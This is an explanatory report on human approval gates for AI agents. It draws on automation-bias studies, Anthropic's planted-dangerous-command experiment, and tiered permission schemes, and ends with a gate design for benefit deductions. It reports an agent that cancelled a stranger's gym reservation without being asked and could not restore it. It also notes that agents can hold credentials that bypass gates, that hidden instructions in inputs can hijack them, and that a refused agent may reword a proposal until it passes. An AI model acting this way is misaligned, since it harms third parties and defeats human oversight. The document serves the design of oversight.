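Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*). The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, and those with access to a risk score looked at it only after reaching an initial view.

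The researchers found only two decisions that a score changed. In one, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. A score of 16 out of 20 led a caseworker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. Otherwise, the teams welcomed scores that matched their own judgment, ignored middling scores and explained away the rest.

Some of the caseworkers' explanations were sound. The tool used only past records, so its score didn't reflect the injury or threat that prompted the new report. But caseworkers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool didn't use criminal records.

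Seeing an algorithm's score only after forming their own view protects people from being swayed by it, which is the purpose of asking a judge to record a provisional sentence first. But they may also dismiss a correct warning. At a typical approval gate, the official sees the proposed answer before forming her own view.

### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic began switching many customers to a default in which an automated check approves or blocks most actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind this decision, including the largest experiment cited here on people supervising an agent.

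Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do a coding task in a specially built environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

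| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a tester had reviewed everything the check let through, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Some commands were evidently hard for both people and software to catch, so adding a tester would have helped even less than one would expect from the testers' overall catch rate.

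Testers also did worse as the session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance stayed level.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. The testers were doing somebody else's task and had nothing to lose if the agent wrecked a test environment. A developer whose own work is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic, which built the check and sells the agent, benefits if customers can leave the agent running without interruptions.

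Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped in this experiment, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. In 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

That post also reports a worse result, in which the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Obviously dangerous commands, like those in the experiment, are easier to judge. Anthropic still advises people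 to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the sessions. But the testers in the experiment would have had to do more than six times better to match the automated check, and a more realistic task seems very unlikely to close that whole gap.

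### Why do people reject plans but not actions?

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. A high rate is unsurprising, since most of what a coding agent does is harmless. But when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time.

The user usually sees a plan once, before the work starts, and it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. She can compare it with what she wants. A permission prompt interrupts her while she is doing something else, and often shows a line of code that she can understand only if she knows the previous 20 steps. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

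The 39% does not measure how often users catch errors. People reject plans because they prefer another method, or because reading the plan made them realise they want something else. Nobody planted a dangerous step in these plans to see how many users would notice. A sensible plan can also lead to a harmful action. An agent that plans to "free up disk space" may delete the only copy of somebody's photographs.

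Approving a plan and approving individual decisions catch different mistakes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the mistake was the plan to average people's incomes, so an official had a better chance of seeing it in the plan than in any single debt notice. For the benefits claimant whose record the agent confused with another woman's, the plan to compare wages with payments is reasonable and the mistake is in her file, so an official is more likely to see it when reviewing her case.

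### What goes wrong with permission prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Failed user review was one of the causes in 105 of the reports.

The most common failure, found in 80 reports, was that the user had turned on automatic approval and so never saw a prompt. In 31 reports, the prompt gave too little information. A few reports involved both failures.

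Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users have at some time switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Many of these users presumably know the risk and accept it because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session, so too many prompts can result in no human approval at all.

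Paying more attention doesn't help when a prompt is uninformative. A request to run an installation script looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. Zhong and colleagues give another example, in which the agent proposes a long line of code to edit one file and offers the option of never asking again about that kind of edit. Even a user who reads every word of such a prompt may not be able to tell which files will change.

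These reports can't show how often approval fails, since people who stop an agent in time have little reason to write about it. But in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, at least some data was permanently lost.

### What separates good approvers from poor ones?

The best approvers have relevant information that the system lacks, and they know which parts of it to use. The bail judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and the defendants involved looked similar in the data it used. The judges differed in how they used the rest of the file. The weaker ones gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from the officer who had prepared the report. In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave more importance to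 demographic factors such as race.

Angelova and colleagues found no difference in years of experience between the two groups, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. However, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that less experienced child welfare screeners followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. That doesn't show that the senior staff decided better, but an agency that relies on its staff to notice faulty scores should worry that it may eventually have no one who has worked without the tool.

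Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner.

As a system improves, its approver has fewer mistakes to catch and may therefore catch a smaller share of them. The earlier example assumed that an official catches half of the wrong proposals whether there are 100 or 10 in every 1,000. If her catch rate instead fell to 20% when there were only 10, she would stop two of them and still block about 20 correct proposals.

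Workload has a similar effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research that found that complicated tasks and time pressure both increase automation bias. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is probably due to both workload and rarity, because a tester who had answered 50 prompts was tired of them and had learned to expect harmless ones. The Colorado caseworkers spent 12 minutes on each report, which gave them time to question the algorithm's output. At that pace, 50 permission prompts would take ten hours, and few developers would spend 12 minutes on even one.

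Feedback should help people improve, but many approvers get little of it, or the wrong kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss an experiment in which ordinary people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial program. Participants were told after each prediction whether it was right. In studies without immediate feedback, people did considerably worse.

A bail judge finds out when someone she released commits a crime, but she never learns whether someone she jailed would have stayed out of trouble. News of a serious crime can also make decisions worse. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other people with low scores, which did not reduce misconduct. A benefits official may hear about a wrongful deduction only if the claimant objects and someone tells her the result.

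Accountability is the hardest of these influences to get right. Some experiments have found that people who must answer for their decisions show less automation bias. But officials who fear blame may choose the decision that is easiest to defend, even when they think another is right. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a competitive election, judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

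A recommendation can also protect judges from blame for lenient decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Where the decision could have gone either way, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm can point to its recommendation.

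This can defeat a second layer of approval, as it did when US immigration software stopped recommending release in June 2017. If officers had been judging each case for themselves, they should have begun to overrule the software far more often. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that they became only slightly more likely to do so, and that supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. The supervisors therefore increased the effect of the software change.

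### From coding prompts to case files

The bail judges overruled a system too often while the testers approved too much, perhaps partly because their tasks differed. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, and prediction, where nobody can be sure. Judging whether a command will delete a database is diagnosis, while judging whether a defendant will return to court is prediction. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, for example in cockpits and hospitals. In prediction they have more often found algorithm aversion, where people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

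A judge deciding on bail or a sentence is therefore in a very different position from a developer answering permission prompts. The judge handles far fewer decisions, has usually formed opinions about what matters, and regards deciding as the job, while the prompts interrupt the developer's work. For judges, the more relevant warning is the evidence that most of them make poor decisions when they override an algorithm.

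The benefits official who checks overpayments is more like the developer, or Michigan's fraud investigators, many of whose findings the state later reversed, than like the bail judges. Whether the claimant earned the money is a question of fact, the proposals look alike, and most of them are correct. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the official has training, a legal duty and a real person's income in front of her, so it would be wrong to assume that she would catch only 13.6% of serious errors. But if she has to approve 50 similar deductions in a morning, an agency would be unwise to assume that she reads the last as carefully as the first.

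The official may not notice a wrongful deduction for a year, whereas the user of a coding agent usually notices at once when it damages files. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed immediately in 83% of the reports where the timing was known.

The studies of judges and caseworkers also involve systems that produce a score and perhaps a brief recommendation. An AI agent can write a page of fluent reasons for withholding €200 a month, and a human approver usually reads that explanation first, though it may leave out whatever doesn't fit. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from its automated check so that they couldn't lead the check to approve something dangerous. When it tested a version that could read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the check was worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

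## Which actions should make an agent stop and ask?

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, so an agent that asks about everything may lose its user's attention before an important request comes up. Designers therefore have to choose which actions need approval, and they should test separately whether the agent has the right to take an action and how much harm a mistake would do.

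### Right and cost

Under the test of right, an action needs a gate if law or legitimacy requires a human to decide on it, regardless of the agent's error rate. A Californian insurer must have a clinician make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, even if its software has never made a mistake. Canada's top two impact levels also require a human decision. Legitimacy is harder to apply than law because people disagree about it, but one defensible rule is that an official must decide whenever the state coerces someone and the rules leave room for judgement.

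The test of cost covers everything else. A gate is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the review:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *c* is the approver's catch rate, *H* is the size of the harm and *r* is the cost of one review.

An action that meets either test needs a gate. If an agency used only the cost test, it would eventually remove gates that the law requires, because *p* falls as its software improves. If it treated every action as a matter of right, its officials would have to spend time approving even database searches.

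### Reviewing everything or reviewing fifty

Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful and cost $2,000 each. A review costs $2, or two minutes of an employee's time. (These figures are invented, but the catch rate of 17% used below is what Anthropic's testers achieved early in a session.) Reviewing every action saves

0.005 × 0.17 × $2,000 = $1.70

per action, which is 30 cents less than it costs. Over the day the company spends $2,000 to prevent $1,700 of harm.

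Now suppose that 50 of the actions are recognisably risky, and that 4 of the 5 harmful ones are among them. The chance of harm in this group is 8%, so each review saves

0.08 × 0.17 × $2,000 = $27.20.

The company spends $100 to prevent $1,360 of harm. Reviewing the other 950 actions as well would cost another $1,900 and prevent only $340.

This comparison overstates the value of reviewing everything because it assumes the same catch rate in both cases. At a 5% catch rate, about what the testers achieved late in a session, reviewing everything saves 50 cents per action, while reviewing only the 50 risky actions still saves $8 per action.

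Approvers also refuse some harmless actions. Let *f* be the share of harmless actions that the approver refuses, and *L* the loss from each refusal. The gate is then worth having if

*p* × *c* × *H* > *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

If the approver refuses 2% of harmless actions and each refusal costs $50 in delay and repeated work, approval costs an average of $2.92 per action in the risky group, still far below the $27.20 it saves. Across all 1,000 actions, it costs about $3 per action, which is more than the $1.70 it saves.

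The formula also gives the chance of harm above which a gate saves more than it costs. Ignoring refusals, this threshold is *r* divided by *c* × *H*. For a harm of $2,000, it is about 6 in 1,000. For an action that could destroy a database worth $1 million, it is about 1 in 85,000. No company can measure a risk that small from its own records, because even 10,000 deletions without an accident would not show whether the risk was below the threshold. For the most harmful actions, designers do better to add a gate based on the size of the possible harm than to rely on an estimate of *p*.

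### What makes an action risky?

A designer rarely knows *p* or *H* for a given action, so agents sort actions by features that are easier to observe. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers one of its earlier agents, describes sorting tasks by the potential harm to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse it. Buying the wrong pair of shoes is only an inconvenience, for example, but OpenAI still required safeguards before the agent completed a purchase. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, use almost the same dimensions, reversibility and impact.

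Whether an action can be reversed depends on what happens after it as well as on whether the software can undo it. A company can delete an order from its own records, but if the order created a contract, the supplier can still demand payment. IMDA gives contracts and sales as examples of changes that are hard to reverse for this reason. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, a guide for users of its agent, warns that an attempt to stop a running action may fail. It advises users to regard an action as done once it has reached the external system.

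Size is usually the easiest feature of an action to measure, whether as a sum of money or as the number of records or people affected. People differ in how much they can afford to lose, so IMDA suggests letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Effects on third parties are easier to miss, because a user judges an agent by what it does for her. An agent that cancels a colleague's reservation to get its user a cheaper hotel room does well by that measure, even though it harms the colleague. *H* in the formula therefore has to include harm to everyone.

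Private data needs separate treatment because disclosure is permanent even when no system has changed. Reading a salary file alters nothing, but if the agent then posts a summary in a shared channel, deleting the post won't make people forget it. It is usually better to require approval before the agent shares the data than before it reads it, though IMDA notes that the risk is already higher if the agent can store what it reads in lasting memory.

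Novelty raises *p*. If an agent starts using a database it has never used before, either its task has changed or something has gone wrong. IMDA recommends requiring approval for such outliers, for example a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also describes how CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can ask again about a kind of command that the user has already allowed. For instance, if a developer has let it download documentation, it can ask again before a similar download that also writes an unexpected file. Material from outside also raises *p*, because web pages and emails can contain hidden instructions meant to take over the agent.

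Small actions can also add up. An agent with a $50 limit on unapproved payments could make 40 payments of $45 in a day and spend $1,800 without asking anyone. A second limit on the running total, say $200 a day, would stop it at the fifth payment. Huang and Zhou recommend budget caps and similar limits because some actions are safe one at a time but dangerous together.

### The gym waiting list

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a report by Australia's ABC News, published on 10 August 2026, of a case in which almost all of these features mattered. A man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to book his gym classes, and it found a way to book them several weeks further ahead than the gym intended. When he was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking system let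 anyone cancel other people's reservations, and that it had already tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

Andrew asked the agent to put the stranger back, but it couldn't, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The details come from Andrew and his messages with the agent, and he works for a company that sells AI products, so the story deserves some caution. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, nevertheless used it to warn that agents may achieve what a user asked for in ways the user never approved.

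A test applied to one action at a time would probably have allowed the cancellation. Most cancellations concern the user's own bookings. If one in 100 is harmful, a lost place on a waiting list is worth $5 and the catch rate is 17%, a review saves less than one cent on average. This agent also couldn't restore the stranger after removing them, but the test could easily miss that because cancelling looks reversible when people can often rebook what they cancel for themselves.

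Cancelling Andrew's booking and cancelling the stranger's may differ only in the booking number sent to the software. A rule that sorts tool calls by name would treat them alike, so the rule also has to check whose booking it is. Andrew had asked a question, and the agent answered it by experimenting on a real person, so an approval gate on only the final booking would have come too late.

The harm would also have grown, because the agent would have had to remove two more people to reach the top of the list. If every member used an agent like this, the order of the list would depend on whose agent had acted last. The gym would no longer have a working waiting list, even though each removal might still be worth only $5.

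Asking Andrew for approval might have stopped the action, since he evidently didn't want the stranger removed. Another user might have clicked "yes", because an approver who gains from a harmful action has a reason to overlook the harm. More fundamentally, the place on the list didn't belong to Andrew, so he had no authority to approve its removal. The agent should have refused without asking him.

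Huang and Zhou check each action in a fixed order. Rules that forbid actions come first, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and a person decides whatever is left. The gym also needed its own rule. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's booking software never checked whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it. That check would have blocked the attempt regardless of Andrew's instructions or his agent's choices.

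### Tiers in published schemes

Most published schemes sort actions into three or four tiers. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls its tiers "autonomous", "notify" and "approve". In the "notify" tier, the agent tells an operator what it is doing but doesn't wait for a reply, so this tier is monitoring rather than a gate. AWS also recommends using software to filter out actions that break a policy, so that human reviewers are left with the ambiguous cases.

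IMDA lists kinds of action that need approval and lets each organisation set its own tiers. Its framework includes a case study of Dayos, a business software company that let an agent handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The third criterion is about *c* and *r*, which many schemes leave out.

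| Scheme | Runs without approval | Needs approval first | Off limits to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Low-risk, reversible actions; medium-risk actions, with notice to an operator | High-risk or irreversible actions | Actions that break a policy |
| IMDA | Whatever the organisation leaves outside its checkpoints | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any the user adds | Tools and data that the organisation withholds |
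| Dayos | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries (60% of requests) | Changes to account lists, repairs to links between systems (30%) | Launching new software, security changes (10%) |

Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, and a reviewer checks a sample of the agent's actions every two weeks. But access to confidential files probably isn't fully reversible. If the agent lets the wrong employee read them, the company can withdraw access two weeks later, but the employee will still know what was in them. AWS's top tier, by contrast, is too broad. Taken literally, "irreversible" includes sending a thank-you email, and a company that required approval for every email would soon exhaust its approvers.

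AWS and Dayos sort actions only by cost and practicality. An agency using AWS's tiers could reasonably classify a €200 deduction as low-risk and reversible, since it can always repay the money, and let the agent proceed. The tiers don't include a check for whether the law requires an official. IMDA comes closer, because its high-stakes category includes final decisions in fields such as law and health care, and actions that may create liability. But an organisation still needs to apply the test of right before sorting by risk.

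### What Dots and ChatGPT ask about

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working when their users are away. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, explains that they use read-only tools in the background to look for ways to help. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a similar example, in which a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees. In both cases the agent reads and drafts alone but stops for approval before it contacts anyone.

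Purchases have a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, at first only for Dots belonging to US Pro subscribers. The user must approve every purchase and complete a security check, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes as a Face ID scan.

A gate on every purchase can be worthwhile because each review costs so little. Suppose a review takes ten seconds, worth about 8 cents to someone who values her time at $30 an hour. If she would catch half of the bad purchases and each would cost her $50, the gate is worth her time as long as the agent gets more than about one purchase in 300 wrong. She will probably catch many of the bad purchases, because a product and a price are much easier to judge than a line of code. The face scan proves who approved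 the purchase, but not that she read the details.

For other apps that people connect to ChatGPT, such as email or calendars, the user can often choose how much it asks. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings:

- **Always ask.** ChatGPT asks even before it reads anything.
- **Allow read actions.** It reads freely but asks before it changes anything.
- **Allow low-risk actions.** It also makes low-risk changes without asking. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
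- **Allow all actions.** It doesn't ask. OpenAI labels this setting an elevated risk and offers it only for some apps and accounts.

According to OpenAI, an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an invitation, editing a file, changing access permissions and making a purchase. These criteria cover most of what makes a single action risky, but not the risk from a long series of small actions. They also leave much to the software that decides which actions are low-risk, and a user who picks the third setting can't easily tell which ones those are.

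Defaults are stricter for workplace use. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, any action that changes something requires human approval unless the person who set up the agent decides otherwise. ChatGPT also doesn't offer "always allow" to people whose employer manages their account. This makes sense because an employee who chose it to avoid the prompts would be accepting a risk for the whole company.

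OpenAI has relaxed some of its rules as its agents have improved. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reports that an earlier agent, released in July 2025, asked before any high-impact action, required users to watch while it sent emails, and refused risky tasks such as bank transfers. Sixteen months later, the company was building a wallet for agents. Dayos similarly plans to reconsider which tasks are off limits as safeguards improve. The test of cost supports relaxing rules in this way, since a lower *p* justifies fewer gates. The test of right does not, so a list of gated actions should record which test is the reason for each gate.

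### Sorting the four steps of the benefits case

The agent's first step, matching the claimant to a tax record, doesn't change anyone's legal position, so the test of right doesn't require a gate. The test of cost is less simple. In the earlier example with 400 errors among 10,000 proposed withholdings, each review cost the agency about €61, including debts blocked by mistake, and prevented about €29 of wrongful deductions.

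Suppose the agent instead stops only when the tax record and the claimant's file disagree about a name, a date of birth or a place of work. If 500 cases have such a mismatch and include 200 of the 400 errors, each review prevents an average of €288 in wrongful deductions and costs about €44, even at the same catch rate of 30%. The catch rate might well be higher, because the official sees the two records side by side and knows what to look for.

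The agent can calculate each debt without approval, but the formula it uses needs a gate because every debt depends on it. Someone who knows the law and someone who knows payrolls should approve each new version of the formula before the agent uses it. Robodebt's income averaging needed this kind of check.

An agent can usually send a letter about a person's debt without approval if the letter shows the relevant records, explains how to object and promises that no money will be transferred for a month. But the agent should stop and ask if the letter threatens a penalty. It should also stop if an earlier letter to the same address came back, because a stranger might open the new one and learn what the person earns and owes.

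The agency must apply the test of right before it lets an agent withhold the money. In an EU country with no law authorising automated deductions, an official must decide every case. If a law authorises them and fixes the amount under a strict cap, the agency can apply the test of cost and send officials only the doubtful cases. If the law forbids undue hardship but leaves officials to judge what that means, an official should decide any case that shows signs of such hardship.

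The agent can't rely on the claimant to mention hardship, because she may not know that it matters. It can check for rent arrears, young children or other deductions. If she already repays €150 a month to the housing office, another €200 looks modest in the benefits agency's file but brings her monthly loss to €350. The agency should also monitor how many deductions the agent proposes. If the number suddenly rises from the usual 200 a week to 900, the agency should hold all 900 until someone finds out why, even if each one looks correct.

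## How is an approval gate built?

Once the benefits agency has decided that an official must approve a withholding, its engineers must ensure that no money is withheld until she does. Besides providing an "approve" button, the software must stop the agent from acting without an answer, send the request to someone authorized to decide, and then carry out exactly what that person approved.

### One withholding, from proposal to payment

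After finishing its calculation, the agent issues a tool call to change the claimant's payment instruction, which would reduce her payments by €200 a month for twelve months. The harness intercepts the call before it reaches the payment system.

The gate works only if the agent has no other way to reach the payment system. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the login for the outside system only to the component that checks approvals. The paper points out that the person who approved a change to shared code used to hold the login needed to make it, but now an agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change somewhere else. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where they can reach the user's own credentials, so they could bypass such a gate.

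Next, the harness compares the call with written rules. Claude Code first checks rules that deny an action, then rules that require approval, then rules that allow it. Anthropic notes that the software enforces these rules, not the model. In Huang and Zhou's scheme, a person sees only calls that no rule has denied or allowed. The difference matters when two rules fit the same call, such as one that allows any payment change under €250 and another that requires approval for any cut to a benefit. Claude Code would send a €200 benefit cut to an official, while Huang and Zhou's scheme would let it through. If no rule fits a call, Huang and Zhou's scheme sends it to a person, which is sensible because nobody has thought about it yet. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's default setting usually lets such a call run or leaves it to an automated check.

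A language model could sort the calls instead, but AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against letting it make the final decision if it has read the same outside material as the agent. Text hidden in an uploaded payslip could cause the model to classify a call as low-risk, but it can't change a fixed rule. Fixed rules can also attach duties to a decision, as Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. For example, the agency's rule might require an official's approval and also require the harness to attach the original tax record.

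The harness then saves the call and the agent's work so far, and pauses the task. The toolkit in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* can store a paused run in a database, so no program has to keep running until the official decides. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can do other work in the meantime, and the call later resumes with the same details.

The official can approve, refuse, amend or ask for more information. If she refuses, her reason should go back to the agent, which may be able to correct the proposal. But an agent that learns the reason can also reword the same proposal until somebody accepts it, so any new request about the same debt should show the earlier refusal. If she amends the proposal, say to €100 a month for 24 months, the harness checks the new version against the rules.

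In outline, the gate works like this:

```
WHEN the agent issues a call
    rule = first match among deny, ask and allow rules; otherwise ASK
    if DENY:   log it, tell the agent, stop
    if ALLOW:  run the call, log it, stop
    request = save(call, evidence, rules version, deadline)
    send the request to an official who may decide it
    pause the task

WHEN someone answers
    if this person may not decide, or the deadline has passed:
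        ignore the answer and log it
    if REFUSE:    log the reason, tell the agent, close the request
    if ASK MORE:  fetch the information, show the request again
    if AMEND:     check the new call against the deny rules,
                  save it, then continue as APPROVE
    if APPROVE:
        if the call, the facts or the rules have changed:
            open a new request
        otherwise:
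            mark the approval as used
            run the saved call under the request number
            log the result

WHEN the deadline passes without an answer
    close the request without running the call
    log "no answer" and alert a supervisor
```

The saved request might look like this, with invented details:

```
Request         W-20417
Effect          Benefit falls from €1,050 to €850 a month,
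                January to December 2027 (€2,400 in total)
Proposed by     Overpayment agent, version 4.2
Evidence        Employer's earnings report, from the tax office
                Claimant's declaration, from the agency's file
Case against    Dates of birth differ: 14 March / 14 May 1987
                Claimant has never declared this employer
                Already repays €150 a month to the housing office
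Claimant        Letter sent 9 November; no reply
To undo         Cancel before 28 December; after that, repay her
Rules           Recovery rules, version 12; hardship rule applies
May decide      Any benefits officer except the caseworker
Answer by       15 December 2026, 17:00; no answer means no action
Approval lasts  48 hours
Fingerprint     9f3c 71ae 02bd
Decision        (name, time, answer, reason)
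```

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the exact text of the call. If anyone changes €200 to €300, the code changes too. Just before acting, the harness computes the code again and compares it with the one the official approved.

Bindschaedler and colleagues make the approval a record that the software must check before it can act. The check covers the content, the version of the rules, and whether the task passed through the right gate on its way to the action. They observe that an ordinary log entry isn't enough for this, because recording that Alice approved doesn't identify what she approved or under which rules. They tested the idea by reconstructing records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. The test shows that such records are feasible, but not that fewer bad actions get through, because the researchers didn't compare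 their design with an approval system in use.

Their check uses the rules as they stood when the transaction began. This keeps the record consistent but could produce an unlawful deduction. If parliament lowers the monthly cap to €150 while the request is waiting, the approval still matches the old rules, so the agency should also check the current rules before it acts. The facts may also have changed. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, advises developers to reread outside information such as prices and policies after a long wait. Here, the harness should check that the claimant hasn't repaid the money or sent an objection since the official last looked.

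### How does the gate avoid deducting twice?

Suppose the harness sends the approved change to the payment system and gets no reply. If it resends the change and the first attempt had succeeded, the claimant may lose €400 a month.

One solution is to let each approval cover only one attempt. In *Agenra* (2026), a proposed language for agents' permissions, even a failed attempt uses up the approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead let the software retry, using the same key, derived from the approval record, for every attempt so that the payment system can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

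The key spares the official a second review, but it works only if the payment system keeps track of such keys, and older systems may not. In that case a fresh approval is safer, but it isn't enough by itself, because an official who sees a familiar request again may well approve it as a formality even though the first deduction has already gone through. The harness should therefore look up the claimant's current payment instruction before it asks the official.

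The pause creates a similar risk because LangChain's software restarts the interrupted step from its beginning when a run resumes. If the agent sends the claimant a letter and then requests approval within the same step, she will get the letter twice. Developers can avoid this by putting the letter in its own step. The agency may also update the agent during a long wait for the official's answer, so OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each paused run and resuming it with the matching version. LangChain also warns that some mistakes in using approval software can repeat an action or cause the software to ignore a refusal.

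### What should the official see?

Many products show the approver very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed agent products and found that some prompts only asked whether to allow an action. Others showed the raw command, which a programmer may understand but most people won't. The most informative prompts compared a file before and after a change or described a whole plan, but most prompts were for single commands and did neither.

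A benefits official needs a similar before-and-after display, written as a plain sentence. "Benefit falls from €1,050 to €850 a month, January to December 2027" is clearer than a database field name and a new value. The harness should build this sentence from the saved call. If the agent writes it, the sentence may describe the intended change rather than the one the call would make.

The evidence should also reach the official without passing through the agent. In this case, a summary by the agent would repeat its mistake about whose tax record it used. If the harness fetches both records from their original databases and shows them side by side, she can see that the dates of birth differ. Each item should be labeled with its source and date, because a report that the employer corrected last week should count for more than the one it replaced.

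AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, the data and the likely consequences, and warns that showing only the proposed action turns review into a formality. The reasoning can be useful, for instance when the official wants to know why the agent ignored a payslip. But it is also the part most likely to persuade her of a wrong answer, so the gate should show it last, or only when she asks for it.

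The case against the proposal is harder to produce. Another model could write one for every file, but if every screen lists three objections, officials will soon learn to skip them. It is better to start with fixed checks. The harness can test whether names, dates of birth and employers agree, and whether the claimant already has other deductions. It should list both the checks it ran and the ones that failed, since an empty list of failures could mean either that the file is in order or that nobody tested it. If the claimant has replied to the letter, the case against should include her reply, unedited.

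"How to undo it" should state how long the decision can be fully reversed and what can't be reversed after that. The agency can cancel this deduction without cost until 28 December, when it prepares the January payments. After that it can repay the money, but it can't reverse a missed rent payment. An official who reads only "reversible" might take a greater risk than if she knew this.

All of this has to fit on a screen that someone will read. AWS recommends highlighting the main factors and keeping the full material in storage that requires the same login. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose saving exactly what the reviewer saw, including the version of the software that displayed it. If the claimant appeals, the agency can then check whether the two dates of birth were on the screen when the official approved the deduction. The record also matters to the official, since it would be unfair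 to blame her for missing something the screen didn't show.

### Should the official answer before she sees the proposal?

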